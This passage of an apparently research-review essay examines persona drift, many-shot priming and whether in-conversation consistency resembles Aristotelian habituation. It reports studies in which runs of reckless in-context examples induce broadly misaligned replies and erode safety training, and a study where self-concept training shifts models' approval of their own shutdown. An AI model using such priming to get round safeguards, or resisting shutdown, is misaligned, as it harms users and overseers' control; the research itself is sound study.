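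Chen's scores are dependable only for large differences, because human raters agreed well about extreme replies but hardly at all about those in the middle of the scale. Chen therefore relies only on comparisons between the extremes. Chen also cut and shuffled whole turns, including the user's messages, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the model's own words.

A better test would take one conversation in which the model had settled into a persistent manner and create four versions of it, pairing original or neutral user messages with original or neutral model replies. If the manner persisted with neutral user messages and the original replies, but not with the original user messages and neutral replies, the model's own text would be sustaining it. Attributing the same replies to a different assistant would then show whether any of the effect was commitment.

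Lock-in also isn't inevitable. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that after an agent lost its system-level instructions, its conversation history sometimes sustained its persona and sometimes undermined it. The conversation could appear to recover even when the agent had not recovered its identity. Agents that kept the instructions usually spoke as the persona while acknowledging the underlying model, whereas recovered agents differed in whether they used "I" to mean the persona or the model. A test that scores only tone could therefore miss the loss of a persona.

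### Reminders

Developers who want a persona to last can repeat it during the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms in the latest exchange, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

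Some students received a two-sentence reminder to follow their persona, and others received the full description again. The reminders came either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far from its starting point. In a fifth version, a separate model compared the student's current symptoms with the earlier ones and wrote a specific instruction about what to change. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline once reminders could take effect:

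| Reminder | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, when drift detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when drift detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when drift detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder helped, but none stopped the decline. Reminders triggered by signs of drift worked no better overall than reminders on a fixed schedule, perhaps because a triggered reminder always comes after some drift has happened. Specific instructions had a large advantage, but the model that wrote them saw the ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so the instructions were partly tailored to the scoring. Some of the decline may also come from the conversation itself, since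 a student who has already described a distracted morning has less reason to show every symptom again.

Leins and colleagues didn't separate the student's replies from the friend's, but their method offers some evidence about how a model's own replies affect its persona. The software showed each reminder for a single reply and then deleted it, while the reply stayed in the context. If replies in character were enough to sustain a persona, each reminder should have had a lasting benefit. Instead, on the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady over stretches with a reminder (changes of −0.55 for the short version and +0.82 for the full one) and fell by about 5 points over stretches without one. The stretches without reminders include the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast.

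The effect of a reminder that stays in the context can last much longer. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange telling the model that it was an AI with no aesthetic preferences and showing it how to answer briefly. Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the improvement persisted when the test question came more than 50 messages later. Exchanges of the same form on unrelated topics also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit did not depend on the reminder's content. The reminder also nearly told the model to give the answers that the judge scored highly.

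Even so, an old exchange of about 78 tokens still influenced the model after much more text had followed it, which would be unexpected if the model strongly favored recent text. Comparing this result with the student simulations suggests that stating the persona explicitly may do more to preserve it than the model's own example of acting it out. The two experiments used different personas and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Repeating Leins and colleagues' simulation with the reminders left in the context for half of the students could test this directly.

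## How repeated behaviour in the context accumulates

If a few consistent turns can set a chatbot's manner, a long run of them should have a larger effect. Many-shot priming is a change in a model's behaviour caused by many examples of that behaviour in its context. The examples don't have to be good or come from the model. In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), showing a model earlier attempts at a task raised the share of new attempts that matched an earlier one from 16.3 to 34.3 percent. Matches to the lowest-scoring attempt increased more than matches to the highest-scoring one.

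Researchers couldn't study long runs of examples until context windows grew. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, which limited experiments to a handful of examples, while GPT-4o can read up to 128,000. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues used longer contexts to include hundreds or thousands of solved examples, and performance improved substantially on a range of tasks. More recently, researchers have tried to predict how a model's behaviour changes with each added example.

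### Adding up the evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat each example as evidence about which behaviour is under way. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 short exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular character would, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question was whether the assistant would make a particular statement. The character would answer "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the rest, so the model couldn't match the character by always giving the same answer. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to give the character's answer to a new question.

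Their formula is:

log-odds of the behaviour = *b* + *γN*^(1 − *α*) + *am*

- *N* is the number of examples in the context.
- *b* is the log-odds of the behaviour before any examples.
- *γ* (gamma) is the amount of evidence that the first example adds.
- *α* (alpha) sets how quickly later examples lose value. At 0, every example adds the same amount.
- *m* is how far the researchers push the network's internal state towards the character, and *a* is the effect of each unit of push.

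The push is similar to the one Armstrong applied along the shared yes-or-no direction. In an ordinary conversation, *m* is 0, so the last term disappears and leaves Bayes' rule on the log-odds scale, where evidence is added rather than multiplied.

Suppose a behaviour starts with a probability of 1 percent, and each example adds 0.46 to its log-odds (so *α* is 0):

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability |
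|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 5 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 15 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 20 | 4.6 | 99% |

Adding 0.46 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.58, so each example is about 1.58 times as likely to appear if the behaviour is under way as if it is not.

Each example adds the same amount of evidence, but its effect on the probability depends on the current odds. At the start the odds are 1 to 99, and the first example raises them to 1.58 to 99, which is still only 1.6 percent. When the odds are even, the same evidence raises them to 1.58 to 1, or 61 percent. The first five examples therefore add 8 percentage points and the next five add 41. If the model always picks the most likely answer, a user would see no change for nine examples and a complete reversal at about the tenth, even though that example adds no more evidence than the others.

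### Diminishing returns

In practice, later examples usually add less than earlier ones. Suppose *α* is 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. The first example still adds 0.46, but the second adds only 0.19 and the hundredth adds 0.02. The behaviour now takes 25 examples to reach 9 percent, 100 to reach 50 percent and 225 to reach 91 percent. The curve is lopsided, because going from 50 to 91 percent takes more examples than going from 9 to 50 percent. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the effect of inserted refusals on Llama-3.1-8B levelled off in a similar way.

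Setting the log-odds to zero gives the point at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

examples needed = (−(*b* + *am*) / *γ*)^(1 / (1 − *α*))

In the square-root case this is (4.6 / 0.46)², or 100. If changing the network's internal state adds 2.3 to the starting log-odds, the number falls to (2.3 / 0.46)², or 25. Anything else that raised the starting log-odds by the same amount, such as a suitable system prompt, should have the same effect under this formula. The number of examples a model can read without changing its behaviour therefore depends heavily on its starting log-odds.

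### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues measured the model's answers with 25 different numbers of examples and 33 strengths of push. They fitted *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* to part of the data and predicted the rest. Across five characters, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation for the crossover point was 0.97. Two other small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, gave similar results, although Qwen's crossover correlation was slightly lower, at 0.91.

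The predictions are less impressive than those correlations suggest. The researchers held back some push strengths, not whole characters, so the formula had already been fitted to the model's responses for each character at other strengths. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, and an individual conversation may switch earlier or later. When the push was very strong, the answers fell to chance and the formula no longer applied.

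The much larger Llama-3.1-70B began to match the characters after only a few examples. Llama-3.1-8B needed far more to learn a task in which the usual labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences had been swapped. Traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, fitted the formula less closely, with a correlation of 0.87.

A good fit also doesn't show that a language model carries out Bayes' rule internally. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian curve with three others on seven chat-trained models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. All four fitted about equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. But in small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian curve best predicted the rest of a run from its first 5 percent. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible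 with a Bayesian account but don't prove it.

The Bayesian curve is still useful because it separates a behaviour's starting probability from how quickly examples raise it. In the artificial data, longer examples carried more information and changed the model's predictions faster. If the same is true of conversations, one paragraph in a strong style should shift the model's predictions more than a single "Yes" does. Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training. Their results suggest that safety training lowers the starting probability of unwanted behaviour but doesn't prevent a long run of examples from bringing it back.

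### Discussion, reading and changes of view

A conversation is more likely to contain arguments, documents and the model's replies to them than fifty neat examples of the same behaviour. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such material also changes what a model says and does.

They asked each model a set of questions, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the same questions again. Some questions asked for a stated view. Others gave the model a job to do, where its choice of action implied a view. A model might say that it supports veganism, for instance, and then have to choose a restaurant. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a possibly unsafe request. In the reading task, a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered survey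 questions on subjects such as gun control. These are the percentages of views and actions that changed:

| Model | Stated views after debate | Actions after debate | Stated views after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
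| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

Debate changed more stated views than reading did in all four models that did both. But the questions were different, and for the debates Geng and colleagues chose safety requests on which the two models had disagreed, so the table doesn't show that debate has a stronger effect than reading. Some of the smaller changes may also be ordinary variation between runs.

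In another set of conversations, one model tried to persuade another with a single technique, such as offering facts or appealing to empathy. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 61 to 73 percent of them, depending on the technique, and Claude Sonnet 4 did in 15 to 29 percent. The technique made no clear difference to either model's actions.

Stated views and actions also changed at different times. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated views early and then mostly levelled off, while their actions kept changing. Under the evidence formula, this could happen if an action starts further from the halfway point than the matching statement and so needs more evidence to cross it, though Geng and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Whatever the cause, asking a model for its opinion may not reveal how much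 a long conversation has changed what it will do.

The effect of reading more depended on the text. With two conservative books, shifts generally kept growing as the excerpt lengthened from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With two progressive books, a shift usually appeared early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction. When a model did its own research online instead of reading a set text, at most 11 percent of its stated views changed. This may be because research software keeps short excerpts and summaries in the context rather than whole documents.

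Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text caused the change. On ten survey questions, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers after reading conservative texts. It still changed 83 to 90 percent when they blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question, up to 200 at a time. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than particular information in it. But Grok 4 also changed 90 percent of its answers when it read only the 50 closest sentences, and 77 percent when it read only ten. The closest sentences and the rest of the text were each nearly enough alone. We would expect this near the top of the evidence curve, where removing some evidence hardly changes the answer.

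Both models' arguments were in the context of every debate, and Geng and colleagues didn't measure their effects separately. A model's own arguments might have helped to keep its position the same or helped to change it.

### From narrow examples to a broader character

The characters in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment answered questions about themselves, so the examples described the character fairly directly. Examples on one narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. When a narrow bad behaviour leads to broadly harmful or reckless conduct, researchers call it emergent misalignment. They first observed it in models given extra training on such behaviour. Afonin and colleagues then reported that examples in the context could produce it without changing the weights.

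Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight answers containing reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions. When the answers appeared as sample exchanges for the model to continue, its replies were clearly misaligned 31 percent of the time after the financial advice and 32 percent after the sports advice. When the same answers appeared as documents to consult, the rate was below 1 percent for both kinds of advice. On the 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, health or crime, the rates with sample exchanges were still 29 and 31 percent. People who rated a sample of the replies without knowing which condition they came from found a similar gap.

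Harmful text therefore changed the model's character only when it looked like behaviour for the model to continue. Sensible advice never produced misaligned replies, even when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same manner. Instructing Gemini in a system message to treat the examples as untrusted evidence reduced the rate of misaligned replies to zero in tests where it had been 40 to 56 percent.

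The effect did not appear in every model. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 11 percent of the time after the financial examples, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none. Those three models produced only 32 replies per condition, so the tests could have missed a rate of a few percent.

With two examples of reckless financial advice, Gemini's rate was already 41 percent. It stayed at about 40 percent with eight examples, then fell to 27 percent with sixteen and 8 percent with sixty-four. If the effect simply accumulated, the rate would rise or level off. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the fall may reflect which examples they added or the length of the prompt. But Gemini also refused more often as the prompt grew. The formula accounts only for whether the behaviour is under way, while a long enough run of reckless advice may also suggest that somebody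 is trying to manipulate the model.

### Supplied examples and a model's own replies

All of these examples were text inserted into the context. A model's own repeated replies might influence its later behavior more, because the model produced them or because they are the kind of text it continues most easily.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the first possibility. They placed the reckless answers in the assistant's earlier turns and then asked an unrelated question. Without a request to continue the pattern, Gemini's replies were misaligned at most 5 percent of the time and Grok's never were. On the same questions, the written-out sample exchanges, which left a space for the next one, had produced rates of 53 to 68 percent in Gemini, so bad behaviour in the assistant's own turns had much less influence.

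They then added the request to continue, and compared answers in the assistant's turns with the same answers returned by a software tool:

| Model and subject | In the assistant's turns (%) | From a tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, money | 52 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 46 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1, money | 35 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19 | 2 |

Gemini followed the pattern about equally often regardless of its source, which is consistent with priming. Grok followed it almost only when the answers appeared to be its own, which is consistent with a commitment effect. But a model could also show this gap because it has learned not to follow instructions to imitate a tool's output, or because the two kinds of conversation differ in structure as well as in apparent author. Grok's gap also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple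 tests. Attributing the answers to another assistant would be a better comparison.

The second possibility, familiarity, has some support from work on problem solving. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), models solved problems better with their own worked solutions as prompt examples than with solutions from a dataset or a stronger model, even when some of their own solutions had wrong answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. The proposed explanation, which doesn't involve ownership, is that a model can more easily use reasoning that resembles what it would have written. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model's own replies change its character more than other replies do.

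No published study seems to have tested whether a long run of replies that a model generated changes its later conduct more than an equally long run of supplied replies showing the same behaviour. Nor has anyone fitted the evidence formula to the same run of replies twice, once with the replies attributed to the model and once with them attributed to another source. If a commitment effect grows with repetition, *γ* should be larger when the replies appear to be the model's own.

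An experimenter can also insert ten examples of a behaviour that has a 1 percent chance of occurring, whereas in the example with steady evidence, a model would produce such a run by itself in fewer than one in 100 billion conversations. Bigelow and colleagues' derivation treats examples of the opposite behaviour as evidence against the first, although they tested only runs without exceptions. A behaviour that starts at 1 percent will usually be absent from the first reply. If a model's own replies count as evidence in the same way, that absence lowers the behaviour's chance in the next reply to 0.6 percent, while a behaviour that starts at 60 percent rises to 70 percent once it has occurred. Repetition would then strengthen whatever the model was already more likely to do, and a rare behaviour would usually need outside influence, such as an instruction or a user's example, before it could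 sustain itself.

Real models may match the rate of errors in their past replies rather than add those replies up like votes. They seemed to do this in the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues. The models that avoided this by reasoning first did not refer back to their earlier answers as they reasoned. A model that works out each answer afresh may take little evidence from its earlier replies, however many there are.

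## Whether consistency within a conversation is a form of habituation

Behaviour that strengthens as it repeats resembles habituation, the process by which Aristotle thought people acquire their characters. In Book II of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that people become good builders by building well, just by dealing justly with others, and brave by facing danger. As he puts it, "states of character arise out of like activities". Bad practice works the same way, so a danger that helps make one person brave can help make another a coward. If something like habituation happens during a conversation, a chatbot that has given twenty cautious replies has become more cautious, at least until the conversation ends.

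In psychology, "habituation" means nearly the opposite of what it means in ethics: a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. For example, someone who moves in beside a railway line soon stops noticing the trains. A chatbot that reacted less each time the same insult was repeated would show habituation in the psychological sense, but the argument here concerns only the ethical sense.

### What habituation requires

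Book II and its modern commentators suggest five criteria for habituation:

- The change grows with repetition. One brave act doesn't make a person brave, and Aristotle thinks that the habits people form when young make "all the difference".
- It comes from the agent's own acts. *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* contrasts acting with observing others, and argues that practising virtuous actions can itself transform a person's motives.
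- It extends to new situations. Justice requires different things of a judge and a shopkeeper, so a just person has to do more than repeat one act.
- It outlasts the occasion. According to Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, a beginner practises in order to become someone who acts from "a settled state of character".
- It shapes what the agent notices and wants. On Burnyeat's reading, people haven't really learned that an action is just until they value it for being just and take pleasure in doing it.

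Because of this last criterion, "habit" is a slightly misleading translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* explains that *hexis*, his word for a virtue, means an active condition that a person maintains, not a mindless routine. Full virtue also requires people to know what they are doing and to choose it for its own sake. A chatbot needn't meet that standard for the comparison to hold, since cowards form their characters by the same process, but it would need to acquire a disposition rather than just a longer transcript.

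### The argument for short-lived habituation

The case for calling consistency in a conversation "short-lived habituation" has six premises:

1. A process is habituation if it meets the five criteria, whether the resulting disposition lasts for decades or for an hour.
2. Repeating a behaviour in a conversation makes the model more likely to repeat it again.
3. The model's own replies cause this change.
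4. The change affects replies on new subjects.
5. It affects what the model notices and prefers.
6. It outlasts the request that first prompted the behaviour.

The premise that repetition strengthens a behaviour has fairly good support. Bigelow and colleagues could predict how a model's behaviour changed as examples accumulated. But the manner that Chen measured stopped growing after about six turns, drift in coding sessions often appeared early and then levelled off, and Gemini's reckless replies became rarer when the number of examples rose from eight to sixty-four. Levelling off is compatible with habituation, because people's habits also stop growing stronger eventually, but the decline in Gemini's reckless replies is harder to explain.

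The evidence that the model's own replies cause the change is much weaker. An essay on Putin shifted a model's ratings even when the user supplied it, and Gemini copied reckless answers from a software tool about as often as its own. But Grok rarely copied the tool's answers, and in the latitude experiment a visible answer affected Gemma only when the prompt attributed it to Gemma. Most studies of long conversations didn't separate the effects of the model's replies from those of the user's messages.

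The change extends to new subjects in some models but not others. Examples of reckless financial advice led Gemini 3.1 Pro to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave none. Lu and colleagues found that how far a persona drifts also depends heavily on the subject.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured persistence directly in refusals, factual errors and flattery. They added the chance that a behaviour recurs after a reply that shows it to the chance that it stays absent after a reply that doesn't. If the previous reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. On one set of requests, three open-weight models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and answered 67 percent of the time after an answer, for a sum of 1.57. For factual errors, the sum was only about 1.1.

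However, Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before it. Two similar requests often both deserve a refusal, whatever the model said first, so their similarity could explain much of the pattern. The carry-over faded when the questions were shuffled, as we would expect if similarity had produced it. A disposition that extended to new situations should have survived the shuffling, so the result counts against habituation, or at least against a broad form of it.

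*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined directions inside the network that represent concepts such as whether a statement is factual. These representations could shift substantially within one conversation, and the shifts appeared larger in bigger models. So a conversation can change how a model internally classifies what it reads. Geng and colleagues found that it can also change which actions a model takes. Neither result isolates the effect of the model's own replies or shows that a model comes to value an action for its own sake.

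Persona lock-in supports the claim that a behaviour can outlast the request that prompted it. Chen's chatbots kept their manner after a generic system prompt replaced the original one, but their earlier replies were still in the context.

### The objection that the model only rereads a record

Even if every premise about behaviour were true, a critic could object that the conversation hasn't changed the model. The weights are the same at the twentieth reply as at the first. Only the input has grown longer, and the model would respond to it in the same way if it had never taken part in the conversation. On this view, a chatbot resembles a person who reads an old diary and decides to act in keeping with it, which is closer to self-perception theory than to habituation.

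One reply is that context can act like a temporary change of weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) provides the mathematics for this, although it is about in-context learning, not character. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention gathers information from the context and a feed-forward network then processes the result. This network begins by multiplying its input by a table of weights, *W*.

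Let *a* be the output of attention when the model reads only the current token, and let *c* be the output when it also reads the context. In the simplest version of the argument, the context affects the feed-forward network only by changing its input from *a* to *c*. Dherin and colleagues look for a change in the weights, Δ*W*, that would have the same effect without the context:

(*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wc*

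Many changes satisfy this equation. The smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is:

Δ*W* = *W*(*c* − *a*)*a*ᵀ / |*a*|²

Here *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row, and |*a*|² is the sum of the squares of its entries.

Suppose one unit of the feed-forward network has the weights (1, 3), and attention produces (2, 0) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The unit computes 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2 without the context and 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 with it. The formula changes the weights by 3 × (2, 0) / 4 = (1.5, 0). With the new weights, (2.5, 3), the unit computes 2.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 5 without the context.

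In a full table of weights, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row, *a*ᵀ. This makes the change rank-one, which is about the simplest kind a table of weights can undergo.

The derivation assumes that *a* isn't zero. Real layers also have a connection that carries the output of attention around the feed-forward network, so Dherin and colleagues add a second correction for that path and repeat the calculation for each layer. They tested this in a ten-layer model trained on small regression problems. The outputs of the original network with the context and the altered network without it differed by about a millionth.

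### What the equivalence doesn't establish

The altered weights are correct for only one token. Suppose that for another token, attention produces (0, 2) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The unit should compute 7, but the altered weights give 2.5 × 0 + 3 × 2, or 6, just as the original weights do. This token needs its own change, (0, 0.5). The exact equivalence therefore requires a new set of weights for every token, so it doesn't describe a settled disposition, which would be a single condition that produces different acts in different situations.

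Dherin and colleagues accept that, in general, no single fixed change can exactly represent a context. As an approximation, they find the fixed change that best fits a sample of up to 100 tokens. In a one-layer network trained on regression problems, the approximation worked better on new tokens as the sample grew. A fixed change of this kind would be a better candidate for a disposition, but the model doesn't compute one during a conversation.

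They also show that the changes produced by successive tokens have the form of gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that developers use to train networks. This form alone isn't evidence that the model learns as it reads because, as they point out, any sequence of changes to the weights can be written this way with a suitable measure of error at each step. The link to training is more substantial in a special case with simplified attention and hand-picked weights, where reading the examples is equivalent to one ordinary training step on them.

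Later work has applied the result to more realistic networks. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to earlier positions in the text, later layers and the normalisation steps that keep a network's values in range. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, adapted it to Google's Gemma and several other designs. In one test, they asked a small Gemma model for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and recalculated the weights before each new token. At high numerical precision, the altered model chose the same tokens as the original.

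Goldwaser and colleagues warn that even if context can be rewritten as a change of weights, the model doesn't necessarily carry out such a learning procedure. A fixed weight change can also perform badly. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave a small model sixteen examples of simple tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities. The model answered 89 percent of new questions correctly with the examples in its context, but only 13 percent with a fixed rank-one weight change based on the work of Dherin and colleagues. Skianis and Likas tuned only the layer and the size of the change, so a better fixed change may exist.

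A more basic problem is that the equivalence holds for any context, including a train timetable or a message from the user, and even for an untrained network with random weights. If it were enough for habituation, reading a timetable would habituate a model. The equivalence does answer the objection that only a change of weights can alter a model's dispositions, because context can have exactly the same effect on the next token. But it gives no reason to think that a model's own replies have the special role that acts have in Aristotle's account.

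### The transcript is deleted

If a developer deletes a chatbot's twenty cautious replies and the stored vectors the network computed from them, any caution those replies added disappears too, just as the turns Chen added lost their effect once they left the context. By contrast, a soldier who forgets every battle he fought may still be brave, because the practice changed more than his memories.

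If the developer instead saves the transcript and reopens it a year later with the same weights, the caution returns at full strength, while a person's habits usually weaken without practice. "Short-lived" is therefore not quite the right word for the effect, which can recur for as long as the transcript and weights are kept. This also weakens the premise about duration. The effect differs in kind from a settled character because it depends entirely on a record, whereas a difference in duration alone might be only a difference in degree.

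### Another model's words are inserted

An experimenter could have a different model write the twenty cautious replies and insert them as the chatbot's own. If the wording is identical, the next reply does not depend on which model wrote them. A person, by contrast, does not become brave just by reading a forged diary of their own brave acts. Someone who believed the diary might start to act bravely and eventually become brave by doing so, but the diary would have worked by changing a belief.

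A conversation can't strictly meet habituation's requirement that the change come from the agent's own acts. At most, the change can depend on acts that appear to be the model's own. A commitment effect is still possible, but it is more like a belief about one's past than like practice.

A related question is whether a single reckless reply, inserted among cautious ones, changes the replies that follow. *Virtue, habituation, and voluntariness* criticises one interpretation of Aristotle for leaving no room for virtuous actions that are out of character. People can act out of character, well or badly, without acquiring a new character. *OSPD* (2026), which trains models to play characters, describes character as much more fragile, with one out-of-character reply corrupting everything that follows. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because when Lu and colleagues asked a Qwen model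 to play a corrupt broker, it returned to its normal range after several ordinary requests.

### One conversation continues in two copies

A developer can also copy the conversation and continue it with two different users, one who wants bold guesses and one who wants every doubt spelled out. Both copies begin with the same caution, but one may then become bolder and the other more cautious. If the agent is the set of weights, it is becoming bolder and more cautious at once, while thousands of other conversations push it in other directions, so none of these tendencies could be its character. If the agent is the individual conversation, each copy has its own disposition, and both share the history from before the copy was made.

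The idea of habituation therefore makes more sense if the agent is the conversation. Asking the model whether it is the weights or the conversation wouldn't settle the matter, because training can change its answer. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five open-weight models about an identical deployment with the same weights, context and preferences. The models identified it as themselves in fewer than 1 percent of replies. The rate was 70 percent after training on statements that "I" refers to the weights, and zero after training on statements that "I" refers to the running process.

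These self-descriptions also affected whether the models approved their own shutdown. Models that identified with their weights did so in 74 percent of decisions when an identical copy would take over, but in only 18 percent when an unrelated model would. Before this training, the figures were 47 and 58 percent. A model's view of where it begins and ends may therefore depend on what its developers chose to train, so it isn't independent evidence of who acquires the habit.

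### A summary passes into a new session

If software ends the first conversation and starts a new one with a summary that mentions the assistant's care in stating its doubts, some of that caution may carry over. Drift in coding sessions persisted almost unchanged after this kind of summary. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that supplying a saved state from earlier reduced a measure of decision instability by 82 percent across 12 models. Some older models were much less stable, and one proposed reason is that models with explicit reasoning treat the saved state as a new problem and work through it again.

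A summary of an earlier conversation gives a new session a description of the model's behaviour, so staying consistent with it resembles keeping a resolution more than having a habit. The session would begin in the same way if someone had written that description without any conversation behind it. The summary might also omit a trait that ran through every earlier reply, and the model could then lose it, whereas a person keeps a habit even if nobody writes it down.

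### Training on a model's own transcripts

Temporary behaviour can become lasting if a developer trains the model on transcripts of it. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded replies more likely, and the change remains when the transcripts are gone. A method called context distillation trains a model to give the same answers without a prompt as it gave with one. In Skianis and Likas' experiment, this raised accuracy without the sixteen examples in the prompt to 88 percent, almost the same as with them.

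Developers can do this with a character as well. In *OSPD*, a model with a full description of a character in its prompt teaches a version of itself whose prompt contains less and less of the description, to move the character from the prompt into the weights. *Open Character Training* (2025) trains a model on 12,000 transcripts it generated in character, in which it writes reflections on its own character or talks to itself. These include 2,000 conversations of ten turns each.

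Training a model on its own transcripts comes closer to habituation than a conversation does, because the effect no longer depends on having the earlier text in context. It is still an odd kind of practice, because Aristotle's builders improve as they build, while writing a transcript doesn't change the model until a developer selects that transcript for training. The developer could also train the model on another model's transcripts.

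A lasting change in the weights can also extend less well to new situations than the temporary effect of examples in the context. Skianis and Likas trained a single table of weights on the same sixteen examples, and the model answered 88 percent of questions correctly in the original format. When they reworded the prompts as questions and answers, accuracy fell to 48 percent. The unaltered model, with the examples in its context, still scored 89 percent under the new wording.

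### Whether narrow training changes a model's view of itself

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's character, that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, even when this isn't in the user's interest. Claude might learn from this rule that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about helping the user.

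If that is right, training on narrow behaviour would meet two of the harder criteria for habituation, because its effects would extend to new situations and shape the model's preferences. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten open-weight models on short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions in each training set all reflected one of six beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or lovable, but hardly ever named it.

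The models then chose among six replies to each situation in a questionnaire written by clinicians. In the parts covering other kinds of response, the share of replies expressing the trained belief rose from 16.7 percent to between 31 and 41 percent. In the part on attention and memory, it rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that narrow training can change what a model notices, although the questionnaire measures which reply a model assigns the highest probability, not what it attends to during a task.

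The training also changed how the models behaved. When asked factual questions they could answer, models that had learned reactions based on the belief that they were incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models that had learned the opposite belief. Wu and colleagues predicted this effect before testing it.

They also compared different ways of presenting the same reactions in training. This table shows how far each one shifted the parts of the questionnaire that the training had not covered, in percentage points:

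| Model | The model's own replies | Another person's thoughts | The model's thought record | A worksheet example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The reactions spread furthest when they appeared as the model's own replies, which fits the idea that an agent's own acts matter most. But the thoughts of a person called Sam had most of that effect, and a larger effect than a record of the model's own thoughts. The researchers had also supplied the replies, so even these weren't the model's own acts. The models' judgements about other people changed about as much as their judgements about themselves, so they may have learned a general outlook on people that included their view of themselves.

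Describing the belief in a prompt also shifted the models' choices, but the shift almost disappeared when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how closely each reply resembled the description. The shift from training remained after the same adjustment for the training text. This suggests that training can instil something more general than a prompt does. However, a prompt that describes a character isn't the same as a long run of replies in that character, so a fairer test would put the training reactions themselves in the context.

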